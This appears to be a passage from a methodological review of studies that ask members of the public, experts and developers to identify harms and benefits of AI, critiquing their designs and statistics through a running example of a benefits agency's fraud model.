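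| Group | Highly effective | Partly effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Content creators | 13 (34%) | 7 (18%) | 11 (29%) |
| Technology developers | 17 (44%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |

"Highly effective" was the most common answer in every group. Skeptics thought readers would overlook labels or get used to them, as smokers do with the warnings on cigarette packets. They also expected malicious users to ignore the rule and doubted that anyone could enforce it.

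Kieslich and colleagues describe creators as somewhat more sceptical than the others. The share who thought labels wouldn't work was 14 percentage points higher among creators than residents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 33, even if both groups are treated as random samples. Respondents also judged the rule against their own plots, which differed. A label could keep a reader from being fooled by a fake photograph, but it does little for a copywriter whose client has switched to a cheaper machine. Creators may have been more sceptical because more of their stories were about copywriters.

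### The writer or the character?

The content creators wrote about copywriters, or people like them, because their instructions required the main character to be a content creator. Residents had to write about a news consumer and developers about a technology developer, but the instructions were otherwise the same. The researchers added this requirement after a pilot study with 30 people in the Netherlands, some of whom had found it hard to imagine unfamiliar characters.

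It was a sensible way to get better stories, but it ruined the comparison. A story about a news consumer will tend to involve somebody who reads something false, gets upset and stops trusting the news, whoever writes it. A story about a developer is more likely to involve a hacker, and if it ends well, the developer will probably fix the software. The study found roughly these differences. It attributes the residents' interest in well-being to the fact that they pictured their characters as users of the technology, which is an effect of the character at least as much as of the writer.

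The instruction probably exaggerated the differences between the groups, but the way participants were recruited probably hid some. Working in the IT sector is a loose proxy for developing technology. The sector includes helpdesk workers and payroll staff at software companies, while a machine-learning engineer at a bank or a newspaper might list a different sector. The creators' group mixes reporters with marketing copywriters, and some members had left these jobs. The groups can also overlap, since the researchers describe no rule that kept IT workers or former copywriters out of the residents' group. A journalist who now works for a software company would qualify for all three.

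Whether the groups' scenarios differ because of the characters they wrote about or because of the writers' own experience matters little to a newsroom that only wants to discover possible harms, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to recruit next time. If the differences come mostly from the characters, the newsroom can skip recruiting developers and give ordinary panel members different characters to write about. That won't work if the differences come from experience. The benefits agency from the first section could tell 200 people to write about a delivery driver, but most of them wouldn't know that he is always correcting his declarations.

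A better design would assign the characters at random within each group. A third of each group would write about a news consumer, a third about a content creator and a third about a developer, giving nine combinations of writer and character. The people who code the stories shouldn't know who wrote them. If stories about news consumers feature well-being whoever writes them, the difference comes from the character. If residents write about well-being whichever character they get, the difference comes from the writers. If creators show special knowledge only when they write about creators, that would be the best evidence that professional experience adds something.

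This would need a larger sample. If a theme appeared in 30% of one group's stories and 50% of another's, the researchers would need roughly 90 usable stories per group, or 30 for each combination, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The original study discarded 24% of its stories. At that rate, they would have to recruit about 355 people. Before bonuses and platform fees, this would cost about £3,900, compared with £1,716 for the original 156 people. Testing the third possibility would require even more people.

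The pilot suggests that some residents will write poor stories about developers. The researchers could add a fourth condition in which people choose their own character. A cheaper alternative would be to have everybody write about a news consumer, a role all three groups know from experience. This would show whether the groups differ when they have the same task, though creators would have less chance to use what they know about their work.

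### Chatbot stories without an assigned role

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos dropped the assigned characters in their next study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024). They paid 135 people in the United States $9.75 each to write stories about the future of personal chatbots. Participants could describe good or bad effects, and afterwards they explained why these mattered to them. The researchers removed 15 off-topic stories, and another 14 people withdrew when told that their stories looked AI-written, which left 106 stories.

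| Effect on | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 47 stories (44%) | 40 stories (38%) |
| Society | 5 stories (5%) | 26 stories (25%) |

A story could count in more than one cell. The writers imagined chatbots helping people at work, encouraging them and keeping lonely people company. They also feared that users would lose skills and human contact. Hardly anyone described a benefit to society as a whole. The format may partly explain this, because it is easier to show a chatbot helping one person in 1,000 characters of text than to show it reducing inequality. But 26 people described harm to society in the same format, mostly through unemployment, misinformation or the power of large technology companies.

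Respondents had no assigned role, and their stories ranged widely. About half concerned private life and a fifth business, with smaller numbers on creative work, medicine and education. Kieslich and colleagues are particularly interested in the impacts that only one or two people mentioned, which they call the long tail. One respondent saw AI as a threat to religion, and another thought chatbots could help people with ADHD get through everyday tasks. The researchers suggest taking such ideas to the people concerned, for instance by asking religious groups how chatbots might affect their practices.

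The study also used statistical models to test whether desirable and undesirable impacts were related to nine characteristics of the respondents, such as age, income and interest in AI. The only statistically significant association was that White respondents described undesirable impacts more often than others did (59% to 44%). The researchers found this surprising, given the evidence that AI systems discriminate against people of colour, and called for interviews to explore it. They also warned that the sample was too small for this kind of analysis. Two models with nine characteristics each make 18 tests, which would produce about one significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the finding may need no further explanation.

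### Testing policies on stories that a model wrote

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, who led the Mechanical Turk study, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used the fifty news impacts differently. They had GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, write the stories. They wanted to know whether people would find the harms less serious if the EU's transparency rule applied.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 only the ten themes and asked for ten stories on each. The results were narrow. Nine of the ten well-being stories were about mental harm, and none was about physical harm. The model did better when the researchers named each of the fifty impacts in turn, though it still produced usable stories for only 39 of them. It never produced a usable story about discrimination, perhaps because of its safety training. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and the researchers asked it for ten stories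 per theme rather than for as many different harms as possible. Still, the experiment gives some support for using human writers, whose list was broader than what the model produced from the themes alone.

For each of the 39 impacts, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029, then rewrote each one as if the transparency rule were in force. On average, 234 American raters put the severity of the original stories at 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rule lowered this by 0.38. The drop was 0.89 for copyright problems, 0.72 for loss of autonomy and 0.63 for labour. The researchers found no significant change for education, security and social cohesion. Media fatigue seemed to get slightly worse with labels, plausibly because labels add to what people have to read.

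These figures depend on how GPT-4 portrayed the rule's effects. In one of its rewritten stories, a fabricated political scandal carries an "AI-generated" tag, and news consumers all pay attention to the fact-checkers' corrections. Many respondents in 2023 had doubted that this would happen. The improvement in labour is also odd, because some of them had pointed out that AI-written text would still be cheaper with a label. GPT-4's rewrite determined whether the rule succeeded or failed before the raters judged the story. The method would be fairer if people who expected the rule to fail wrote some of the rewritten stories.

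The ratings were also noisy. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, a later paper by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), reports that agreement between these raters averaged 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. An average over all 117 pairs of stories can still be reliable despite this noise, but the scores for single impacts are much less reliable.

### Asking who should do what

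Between those two papers, the group again asked people for ideas. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), 40 Americans read GPT-4's stories about ten of the news impacts and suggested who should do what to prevent the harm. The researchers used the model's stories because stories written by people tend to combine several impacts. That is reasonable for a survey, though those combinations often show how a harm comes about. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 228 pairs of an actor and an action, with 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with each pair and how high a priority it should have.

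The suggestions people made most often were not always the ones rated highest. Government was the actor people suggested most often, in 27% of the pairs, but it accounted for only 10% of the pairs ranked in the top five for impact. News publishers accounted for 36% of these top-ranked pairs and schools for 18%. People often suggested banning or limiting AI, but the raters put such measures near the bottom. Only one person proposed that companies should need users' consent before training personalisation software on them, but the raters gave it an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

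The number of people who come up with an idea is a poor guide to how many will support it, so it makes sense to have a second group rate what the first group writes. However, the ratings give a policymaker little help in choosing between proposals because most of them were high. Average agreement over all the pairs was 5.65 out of 7, and two thirds of the individual ratings were a 6 or a 7.

In their 2026 paper, Barnett and colleagues try to choose among possible actions against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, earlier respondents' suggestions gave 31 possible actions, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly recombines and slightly alters its best candidates. It scored each combination on how much less harmful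 the stories became after a model rewrote them, how much the researchers judged the actions would cost, and how highly laypeople had rated the actions.

The program chose only one or two actions with equal weights, but eleven on average when harm was the only criterion. In two thirds of the runs that ignored cost, it chose at least one action that the authors considered unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. They take this as evidence that lay opinion needs expert review.

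There were too many stories for a panel to read, so a second model rated them, using instructions that the researchers had tuned to match human scores. On 18 stories that 109 new respondents had also rated, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility.

In the simulation with equal weights, one or two actions lowered severity by 1.28 points, more than three times the average effect that human raters had found for the transparency rule in 2024. Some of this difference is expected because the search looks for the highest-scoring combinations. But such a large benefit from a single transparency measure would be surprising, and the result may owe more to how the model rewrites stories. The authors stress that they measure perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and that the method should only help policymakers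 decide what to examine more closely.

### How often laypeople write the scenarios

Over these studies, the public's role shrank from writing the stories to rating them and suggesting remedies, and then to supplying data for a simulation. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) helps in judging how unusual it was for the public to write the stories. It reviews 59 papers, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. The papers came from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists.

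Laypeople alone wrote the scenarios in 20% of the papers, and laypeople and experts both contributed in another 27%. In a further 17%, experts wrote the scenarios and laypeople assessed them. Laypeople therefore write scenarios fairly often, although the review leaves out journals of futures studies and social science, where the proportions may differ. Only two of the papers used scenarios written by a language model.

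The review counts anyone with a professional background in the technology or the field concerned as an expert. By that definition, both experts and laypeople wrote scenarios for the news study, since its content creators and technology developers would mostly count as experts and only its residents as laypeople.

People who write a story may also have no say in what happens to it. Barnett and colleagues sorted the papers by how much power the participants had. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rank options. In 13, participants could change what the researchers had drafted, and in 17 they helped create the scenarios but did not have equal authority. Participants controlled the process and its outcome in only five papers, and in all five, laypeople wrote every scenario. In one of these, members of ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked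 through their villages together and discussed what technology they would want there. The communities had already collaborated with the researchers for years, whereas a Prolific respondent typically spends less than an hour on a story and has no part in deciding what it means.

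## Questionnaires that ask the public to list harms and benefits

Questionnaires give researchers more control over which consequences people consider than scenario writing does, because scenario writers choose which consequences to follow. Researchers ask separately about benefits, failures, misuse and the people affected, so every respondent has to consider each one. The answers are easier to compare than written scenarios, but they depend heavily on which questions the researchers thought to ask.

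### One answer through a 25-question form

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 295 people in the United States think of a use for AI and then assess it. They recruited on Prolific in ten groups of 30, one for each combination of the platform's five rather crude ethnicity categories and two age bands, 18 to 48 and 49 or over. They paid $9.67 an hour, or about $4 for the median completion time of 25 minutes.

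Respondents read about "Tech-X", a fictional system much like the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a far more capable version five to ten years away. They said whether each should exist and listed tasks it could do. Then they picked the task they expected AI to change most and answered the remaining questions about that task alone:

- how it would benefit individuals, which groups would benefit most, and by how much
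- the same for harm from misuse, and again for harm from failure
- the harms and benefits of never developing it
- whether developers should go ahead, how confident the respondent was, and how likely other people were to agree

The researchers attached examples to the rating scales so that people would use the scales in the same way. A slight benefit was comparable to a free meal, and an extreme one to stopping a war or curing a disease. The examples of harm ranged from jaywalking to terrorism.

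Respondent P175 chose grocery shopping because an AI that did the shopping could give people healthier diets. P175 wrote that misuse would make people more unhealthy, which is just the reverse of the hoped-for benefit. The harm P175 gave for not developing the tool was that people would have to spend a day a week buying groceries, and the benefit was that they "would be forced to go outside and interact in society". P175 decided against the tool, with a confidence of 2 out of 4.

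P10 had almost the same idea, an AI that would track diet and groceries, and saw no harm in going without it. P10 even thought people might take more interest in their own diets without the AI, but still wanted developers to build it.

### The same worry under different questions

P175's worry about isolation is a harm of developing the tool, but P175 mentioned it only when asked about not developing it. Other respondents' answers show the same pattern. The table gives the share of respondents who raised each concern under three of the questions, using the closest matching categories.

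| Concern | Harms of misuse | Harms of failure | Benefits of not developing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on technology | 9.5% | 6.8% | 26.4% |
| Lost learning or skills | 3.7% | 3.7% | 20.7% |
| Less human contact | 2.4% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| Privacy and data security | 10.5% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% | no matching category |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% | no matching category |

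The first three concerns arise mostly when a tool works well and people like using it. A question about misuse is more likely to make people think of a criminal, and one about failure of a wrong answer, so neither is an obvious place to mention a shopper who no longer leaves the house. These three concerns were about three to six times as common in responses to the later question, although the categories don't match perfectly and respondents had had longer to think by then.

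The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. If it asks people to imagine its fraud model failing or a criminal getting hold of it, they will write about wrongful flags and stolen bank details. They may not mention that even an accurate model could make honest people afraid to claim benefits.

The descriptions of the technology also mattered. The Tech-X description mentioned stories, illustrations and paintings, and 13.4% of the tasks people listed involved artistic expression. The Tech-X 10 description mentioned expert-level knowledge and reading massive amounts of data. Art fell to 3.4% of tasks, while data analysis rose from 8.9% to 17.4% and medicine from 4.9% to 10.5%. Tasks aimed at societal problems rose from 0.3% to 8.7%, which Mun and colleagues take as a sign of public interest in such uses. That may be right, but the second description practically suggested some of these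 answers, and people who had just listed tasks for Tech-X had a reason to list different ones for Tech-X 10.

A box labelled "harms" also prompts people to write down harms. Only 1.7% of respondents said that misuse would do no harm, and only 3.7% said the same about failure. In the Mechanical Turk study, by contrast, participants mostly disagreed that the algorithm could do harm. The studies asked about different technologies, but they also set different tasks. Prolific respondents had to write something, and one wrote only "Many things". The share of people who name a harm on a guided form is therefore weak evidence of how many were worried about it beforehand.

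### Harms missing from expert lists

Mun and colleagues say the harms that the public listed complement those on expert lists, such as the one by Solaiman and colleagues. Respondents raised distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which Mun and colleagues say the experts had left out or treated in less detail. Few respondents mentioned environmental harm or the labour behind training data, which the experts had covered.

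Distrust of institutions is a useful addition. One respondent wrote that a failure in medical AI would reduce trust in medical professionals, which could affect patients who had never used the tool. Stalled progress is a less convincing addition, because some of the answers only describe losing the benefit the respondent had hoped for. For example, someone who wanted AI to help with climate change wrote that misuse or failure could set that work back. Stalled progress received the highest severity rating of any theme under misuse, 7.5 on an eight-point scale, but only about six people raised it there. The claim that the two lists complement each other also rests on published taxonomies, since no experts filled in the same form.

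The percentages come mostly from GPT-4's coding. Three of the researchers read about 80 responses and drew up the categories, and GPT-4 then assigned up to four categories to each answer in the remaining responses. On 78 responses the researchers had coded, Cohen's kappa between their coding and GPT-4's was 0.77 to 0.87 for the short answers naming affected groups and 0.51 to 0.67 for uses, harms and benefits. It was lowest for the benefits of developing a use, where GPT-4 and the researchers chose the same category only about half the time.

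Coding of this quality can show that manipulation came up far more under misuse than under failure, but not whether distrust of AI, at 5.1% and 5.8%, differed between the two. The fixed categories are a bigger obstacle to discovering new kinds of harm. If one first appeared among the 215 or so responses that GPT-4 sorted, the model could only put it in an existing category or mark it as needing a new one. A better model would make fewer mistakes but would still use categories based on the first 80 responses.

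### Does imagining life without the tool change the verdict?

Eighty-three percent of respondents wanted developers to build the use they had chosen. Mun and colleagues tested which ratings predicted whether respondents wanted the use built. With the ratings on a common scale, the harm of not developing the use had the largest coefficient (0.27), followed by the benefit of not developing it (−0.20) and the benefit of developing it (0.16). The coefficients for harm from failure (−0.12) and misuse (−0.08) were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that asking about both developing and not developing a use gives deeper insight into people's opinions than asking only about development.

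This is plausible, but the regression is weak evidence for it. The standard errors are about 0.07, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance. Asking how harmful it would be never to build something is also very close to asking whether to build it, and respondents answered the two questions almost back to back.

Many objectors had probably made up their minds before they considered either future. Of the 51 people who opposed the use they had chosen, 28 (55%) had said at the start that Tech-X shouldn't exist, compared with 14% of all respondents.

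Everyone answered the same questions, and Mun and colleagues leave the effects of wording and order to future work. A simple test would be to give half the respondents a form without the questions about not developing the use. If the two halves then judged the same use differently, the questions would have influenced their judgments.

The 83% also partly reflects that people judged their own ideas. Someone asked what AI could do for them will probably think of a task they want help with, and few people would suggest that the government score their benefit claims for fraud. Researchers who want the public's opinion of such a tool have to bring it up themselves.

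### Ten uses that the researchers chose

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people about the harms and benefits of ten uses of AI. This is the published version of the survey whose questions and recruitment the first section described. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to judge five jobs that AI might take over and 97 to judge five personal health tools. The jobs differed in the education needed to enter them, and the health tools in their risk level under the EU AI Act. The paper gives average judgements on a scale from −1 to 1, which the table converts into percentages.

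| Use of AI | Education or risk level | Favoured development | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | some college | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | none required | 63% | 46% |
| Government eligibility interviewer | high school | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | professional degree | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | bachelor's degree | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition optimiser | limited or low risk | 93% | 85% |
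| Healthier food swaps | low risk | 90% | 79% |
| Personal health research | limited risk | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | high or limited risk | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice | high risk | 67% | 62% |

The eligibility interviewer most resembles the benefits agency's tool. One supporter thought it might be less biased than a person. An opponent would have accepted it if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to others. The agency could act directly on such a condition.

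For the jobs, 45% of the conditions that would change respondents' minds concerned effects on society, such as unemployment, and 43% concerned how well the system worked. For the health tools, 37% concerned effects on society and 53% concerned how well the system worked.

Respondents who did not identify as men were about 15 percentage points less likely than men to favour development, after adjustment for other characteristics. For the five jobs, the gap was 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 35. Women were also less favourable in *Particip-AI*, so the gender difference is the most credible of the demographic findings.

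People who had often experienced discrimination were also less supportive of automating the jobs, while people with advanced degrees and Asian respondents were more supportive. Across all ten uses, people who worked at least 40 hours a week were more favourable than people without a job. Strongly liberal respondents were clearly less favourable to development only when the researchers weighted each judgement by confidence. Frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, though this may be because people who like a technology use it more. The researchers tested many characteristics against several outcomes, so some of the weaker associations are probably chance.

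The researchers distinguished cost-benefit reasoning, which concerns outcomes, from rule-based reasoning, which concerns whether something is right in itself, such as "Human interaction is better." Cost-benefit reasons were associated with about 16 points more support for development, and rule-based reasons with 23 points less. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two uses with the least support.

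The form may have produced part of this pattern. Respondents gave their verdict first and then completed either "should be developed because" or "should not be developed because". The first phrase prompts people to name a benefit, and it is hard to think of a moral rule that would require someone to build a nutrition app. Mun and colleagues similarly suggested in their preprint that the pattern might reflect a shortage of positive rules about AI. Because respondents gave their verdict first, the results can't show whether their reasoning led to the verdict or only justified it afterwards.

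They also suggest that people may agree more when they reason in the same way. The IT specialist and the nutrition optimiser drew the most cost-benefit reasoning and the least disagreement. But these were also the most popular uses in their groups, and when 93% of people approve of a use, there can't be much disagreement about it.

The choice of software also affected the results. The preprint used OpenAI's o1-mini to classify the answers, and the published version used GPT-4o. The share of answers about the AI lawyer classified as appealing to fairness fell from 62% in the preprint to 41% in the published version, although the answers themselves had not changed. GPT-4o's agreement with human coders was weakest on societal impact, the category that matters most when using such a survey to assess impacts.

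### Visible faults and hidden ones

A researcher can also describe what goes wrong and see whether people recognise it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, randomly assigned 960 people in the United States to 24 short scenarios, an average of 40 per scenario. Most involved Waso, a chatbot the researchers invented so that opinions of ChatGPT and other real products wouldn't influence the answers.

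Each scenario pairs an everyday use with a failure. In one, a user asks Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and it suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. In another, a student researching a current event receives long excerpts from a paywalled news article.

The scenarios cover 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways that an AI system, its makers or its users cause harm. They include hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), malicious use, poor data quality and problematic data collection. The list comes from the team's earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents. Eight experts in responsible AI checked which failure modes each scenario showed. The researchers then moved two scenarios to another category and recorded further plausible failure modes for four more. The experts' judgments therefore suggested that the original label was wrong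 or incomplete in a quarter of the scenarios, so a respondent whose answer differs from the researchers' hasn't necessarily missed anything.

Respondents were widely aware of faults they could see in the chatbot's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of faults that began earlier, when developers designed and released the system. The main example is problematic data collection. The two scenarios above suggest why. Anyone who reads the ingredients can see the mistake in the recipe, which could put a guest in hospital. The student gets exactly the information they wanted, so a respondent has to wonder how the developer obtained the article to notice a problem.

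This is compatible with the many mentions of privacy in the Mechanical Turk comments, because naming privacy is much easier than recognising that a helpful answer depends on questionable data collection.

The same problem would arise with the fraud model. A claimant can see a letter that stops a payment, but not which past investigations the developers used as training data. To get comments on that data, the agency has to describe it and explain where it came from. Doing so largely tells people what to comment on, so the agency shouldn't count their comments as concerns that the public raised unprompted.

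Li and colleagues also report that respondents raised a wide range of risks, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a few. They attribute this range to their scenarios. That seems likely, since it is easier to think of consequences for a friend with a nut allergy than for "society", but the study had no group that answered without a scenario for comparison.

The researchers left out two failure modes from their original list: weakness against prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, because it overlapped with other categories, and the resources that AI consumes, because this rarely shows up in a single conversation with a chatbot. Environmental harm was also absent from the stories about the news, where the instructions concerned the media. In *Particip-AI*, where the questions asked about effects on individuals, only about two people listed an environmental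 benefit of not developing their chosen use. All three designs gave people little reason to mention environmental harm, so their silence is poor evidence that the public thinks little about it, although that may be true.

### What each format brings out

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different formats, so the table is an inference from studies that also differed in their participants and the technologies they covered.

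| Format | What it tends to reveal | What it tends to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about a described system | concerns already on people's minds, including ones the researchers didn't expect | harms that take effort to work out, especially if the respondent likes the system's purpose |
| Guided questions | harms of several kinds, the groups affected, and conditions for approval | harms that fit none of the questions, and whether people cared about a harm before the question |
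| Ready-made scenarios | whether people recognise a particular fault, and what they think follows from it | faults the researchers left out, or that no single incident shows |

Of these three formats, scenario writing is closest to the open question.

The general problem with guided forms is that they collect more of what their designers already had in mind. *Particip-AI* was created partly by specialists in computer security, who routinely ask how a system could break and how an attacker could abuse it. Its form has a set of questions on each of these topics. Li and colleagues began with a list of failure modes and measured how well the public recognises them. Both approaches are useful to an organisation that already knows which harms worry it and wants details, or wants to know which ones it needs to explain to the public.

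A questionnaire that asks about specific harms is much less useful for finding harms that nobody on the team has thought of. Suppose an agency's staff are worried about bias and data leaks, so they write one question about each. If 200 people respond, the staff will receive 200 answers on each topic and may conclude that they had thought of everything. A delivery driver with irregular earnings might still mention them if he finds a question they fit, or he might write something sensible about bias, as the form asks, and leave.

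The agency can avoid much of this by changing the order of its questions. It should start with an open question, before respondents have seen any categories, and prevent them from editing their answer later. The guided questions can follow, and any scenarios should come last. Comparing each person's first answer with the later ones would show which concerns came up only after a prompt. Respondents will be tired by the end, so if the form is too long, the agency should cut guided questions and keep the open one.

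The questionnaire should also include a question missing from the forms above: who would still be worse off if the model never made a mistake and nobody misused it?

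## How the public's answers compare with those of experts and developers

The main argument for asking a crowd about an AI system is that it will think of impacts that experts miss. Testing this requires giving both groups the same task, which none of the studies described so far did. Other researchers have compared the public with experts or developers, but mostly by asking both groups to rate items on a list, so their results show more about how people weigh impacts than about which impacts they think of.

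### What a fair test would require

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether its 200 panel members found anything that specialists would have missed. It could recruit welfare lawyers, caseworkers and machine-learning engineers, and give them the same description of the fraud model, the same open question and the same 20 minutes. Both groups should answer in the same month, because a scandal after the first group answered would give the second group new ideas. The same coders should then sort all the answers with one codebook, without knowing which group wrote each one.

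An answer that mentions "label bias" almost certainly comes from an engineer, so to hide the writers' identities, somebody outside the coding team could rewrite all the answers in plain language before coding begins. Otherwise, a coder who expects more from experts might read an engineer's vague remark about "errors affecting vulnerable claimants" as covering people with irregular earnings, and credit the experts with the delivery driver's discovery.

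The groups should also be the same size, because larger groups produce longer lists. Suppose one expert in ten would think of a particular harm, but only one layperson in fifty would. Ten experts have a 65% chance of mentioning it at least once, while 200 laypeople have a 98% chance, even though each expert is five times as likely to think of it. If one group is larger, researchers can draw many random subsets of it, each the size of the smaller group, and average the results.

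An agency with a fixed budget may also want to compare groups that cost the same. If an expert costs ten times as much as a layperson, 200 laypeople cost as much as 20 experts, and there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the experts mentions this harm. The crowd would still be better value, but only because each layperson costs so much less.

Even when the groups are the same size, the fact that only laypeople mention a harm is weak evidence that experts overlook it, because a harm that only two or three people mention will often appear in just one group by chance. A better test is to count all the harms that only laypeople mentioned and check whether the count is higher than it would be if the respondents were split into two groups at random.

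The agency's own developers should write their list before they see anyone else's, because people easily convince themselves that they had already thought of an idea they have just read. Reviewers who don't know which group listed each harm should also judge whether it is plausible, since otherwise a group could appear to do best by listing the most implausible harms.

### Why a published list of risks is a poor substitute

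Researchers more often compare a crowd's answers with a taxonomy that experts have published. Barnett and Diakopoulos used Mittelstadt's six concerns, and Mun and colleagues used several lists of harms. Using a published taxonomy is much cheaper than recruiting experts, but it doesn't show what experts would write about a particular system.

Taxonomies leave out most of the detail. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The 24 come from a taxonomy by Peter Slattery and co-authors, who had collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into these categories, an average of roughly 70 per category. The delivery driver's problem would fit easily under discrimination or system failure, so a researcher could conclude that experts already knew about it, even if none of them had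 considered claimants whose income changes every week.

A taxonomy's omissions are equally hard to interpret. Its writers may have known about a harm and left it out because it didn't suit their purpose, as Li and colleagues did with AI's consumption of resources. Or the harm may be newer than the taxonomy. Mittelstadt and co-authors published theirs in 2016, at least three years before the Mechanical Turk workers wrote their comments.

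A taxonomy can also make respondents look less perceptive than they are. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a chatbot proofreads an article about a female chief executive and changes all her pronouns to male ones. The researchers classify this as a data quality problem, which they define to include data that reflects society's biases. A respondent who called the chatbot sexist would have noticed what matters most to the chief executive, but the person coding the answer would have to decide whether it counts as recognising a problem with the data. Comparing answers with a taxonomy works well enough for learning which causes of harm need explaining to the public, but it can't show who would have thought of more harms.

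### What the public and AI's leading figures name

Moreira, Bogucka and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, came closer to comparing the fears and hopes about AI that people name. They asked 330 Americans on Prolific to write down theirs. The sample resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers compared these answers with fears and hopes taken from *Time* magazine's interviews with the 100 people on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. Of these "influencers", 43 were founders or chief executives and 11 were billionaires.

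| | Public | People on *Time*'s list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 330 | 100 |
| Distinct fears | 86 | 56 |
| Distinct hopes | 75 | 71 |
| Distinct fears and hopes per person | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Most common theme | fewer jobs | fewer jobs |
| Other main themes | better social services, irresponsible use, productivity, misinformation | loss of privacy, irresponsible use, innovation, global conflict |

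The number of ideas is a poor basis for comparing the public with the influencers. The public produced more in total, but there were over three times as many of them. The influencers produced more per person, but they gave long interviews, while members of the public could write at most 350 characters per answer. The themes are more informative. Both groups worried most about jobs. Some members of the public also mentioned AI's energy use, which was missing from the stories about the news, so laypeople do think of environmental harm when the question is broad enough.

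The influencers' hopes were more specific than the public's. One influencer wanted simulations that would help driverless cars cope with difficult roads, while a member of the public hoped for AI "doing positive things for mankind". Moreira and colleagues attribute such differences to the influencers' greater knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but a journalist can also ask an interviewee to be more specific, which isn't possible with a text box.

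The interviews are the study's main weakness. *Time*'s journalists tailored their questions to each person's achievements, so someone famous for work on surveillance would have talked about surveillance even if something else worried them more. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that they compared direct answers with press interviews, in which media framing and the wish to make a good impression affect what people say. To reduce the problem, they reworded the interview excerpts to resemble the public's answers, but this couldn't make up for questions the journalists never asked.

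Much of the paper is about how the public ranked the influencers' ideas. After reading some of the influencers' views, participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and chose between pairs of statements according to what they wished "we spent the money on". All 40 statements came from the interviews. Upholding human rights ranked first, strict guardrails fourth, and avoiding a slowdown caused by strict regulation last. The researchers then checked how highly the public had ranked the ideas that each subgroup of influencers mentioned most. This score left out the public's own 161 fears and hopes, so it could not reveal any concern that the influencers lacked.

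By this measure, influencers under 38 were closest to the public and older ones were furthest away. Women and people of colour on the list often differed from the same groups in the public, which is a reason not to assume that people speak for a group because they share its demographics. The evidence is thin, though, because even job losses, the influencers' most common theme, came up only 13 times in the interviews. Women made up 39% of the list, so about five of those mentions were theirs if they raised the theme as often as others did. Women on the list also have very different jobs from most women in the public, and *Time* interviewed them about those jobs.

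Moreira and colleagues contrast the public's fear of losing control of AI with the influencers' emphasis on regulation. They suggest that influencers emphasize regulation to distract people from their interest in making money, but interviews can't establish that motive. The two groups also don't seem to conflict much, since the public participants wanted guardrails and ranked the danger of too much regulation as their lowest concern.

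The paper also compares how hopeful different subgroups of the public were, but these results need rechecking. The results section describes men as less hopeful than women, but the discussion describes them as more hopeful.

### How practitioners, crowd workers and the public rank values

Giving every group the same list is a much better way to compare their priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) is an early example, with three samples from the United States.

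| Sample | Source | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | the survey company Qualtrics, which matched the sample to the census on gender, age, race, region and income | 743 | 516 |
| Crowd workers | Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks | 755 | 607 |
| AI practitioners | 156 from an open call on Twitter, 19 from mailing lists at a large technology company | 175 | 140 |

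The researchers removed everyone who failed more than one attention check. This cut the census-matched sample by 31%, from 743 people to 516, so those who remained may resemble the population less closely than the original sample did.

Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. In the public sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

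Participants then rated individual values for particular systems, such as one a bank uses to reject loan applications. Practitioners rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. The two results are compatible, because choosing five of 12 values measures how a value ranks against the others, while a rating measures its importance on its own. But a reader who saw only the first result would conclude that developers care more about fairness than the public does, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite.

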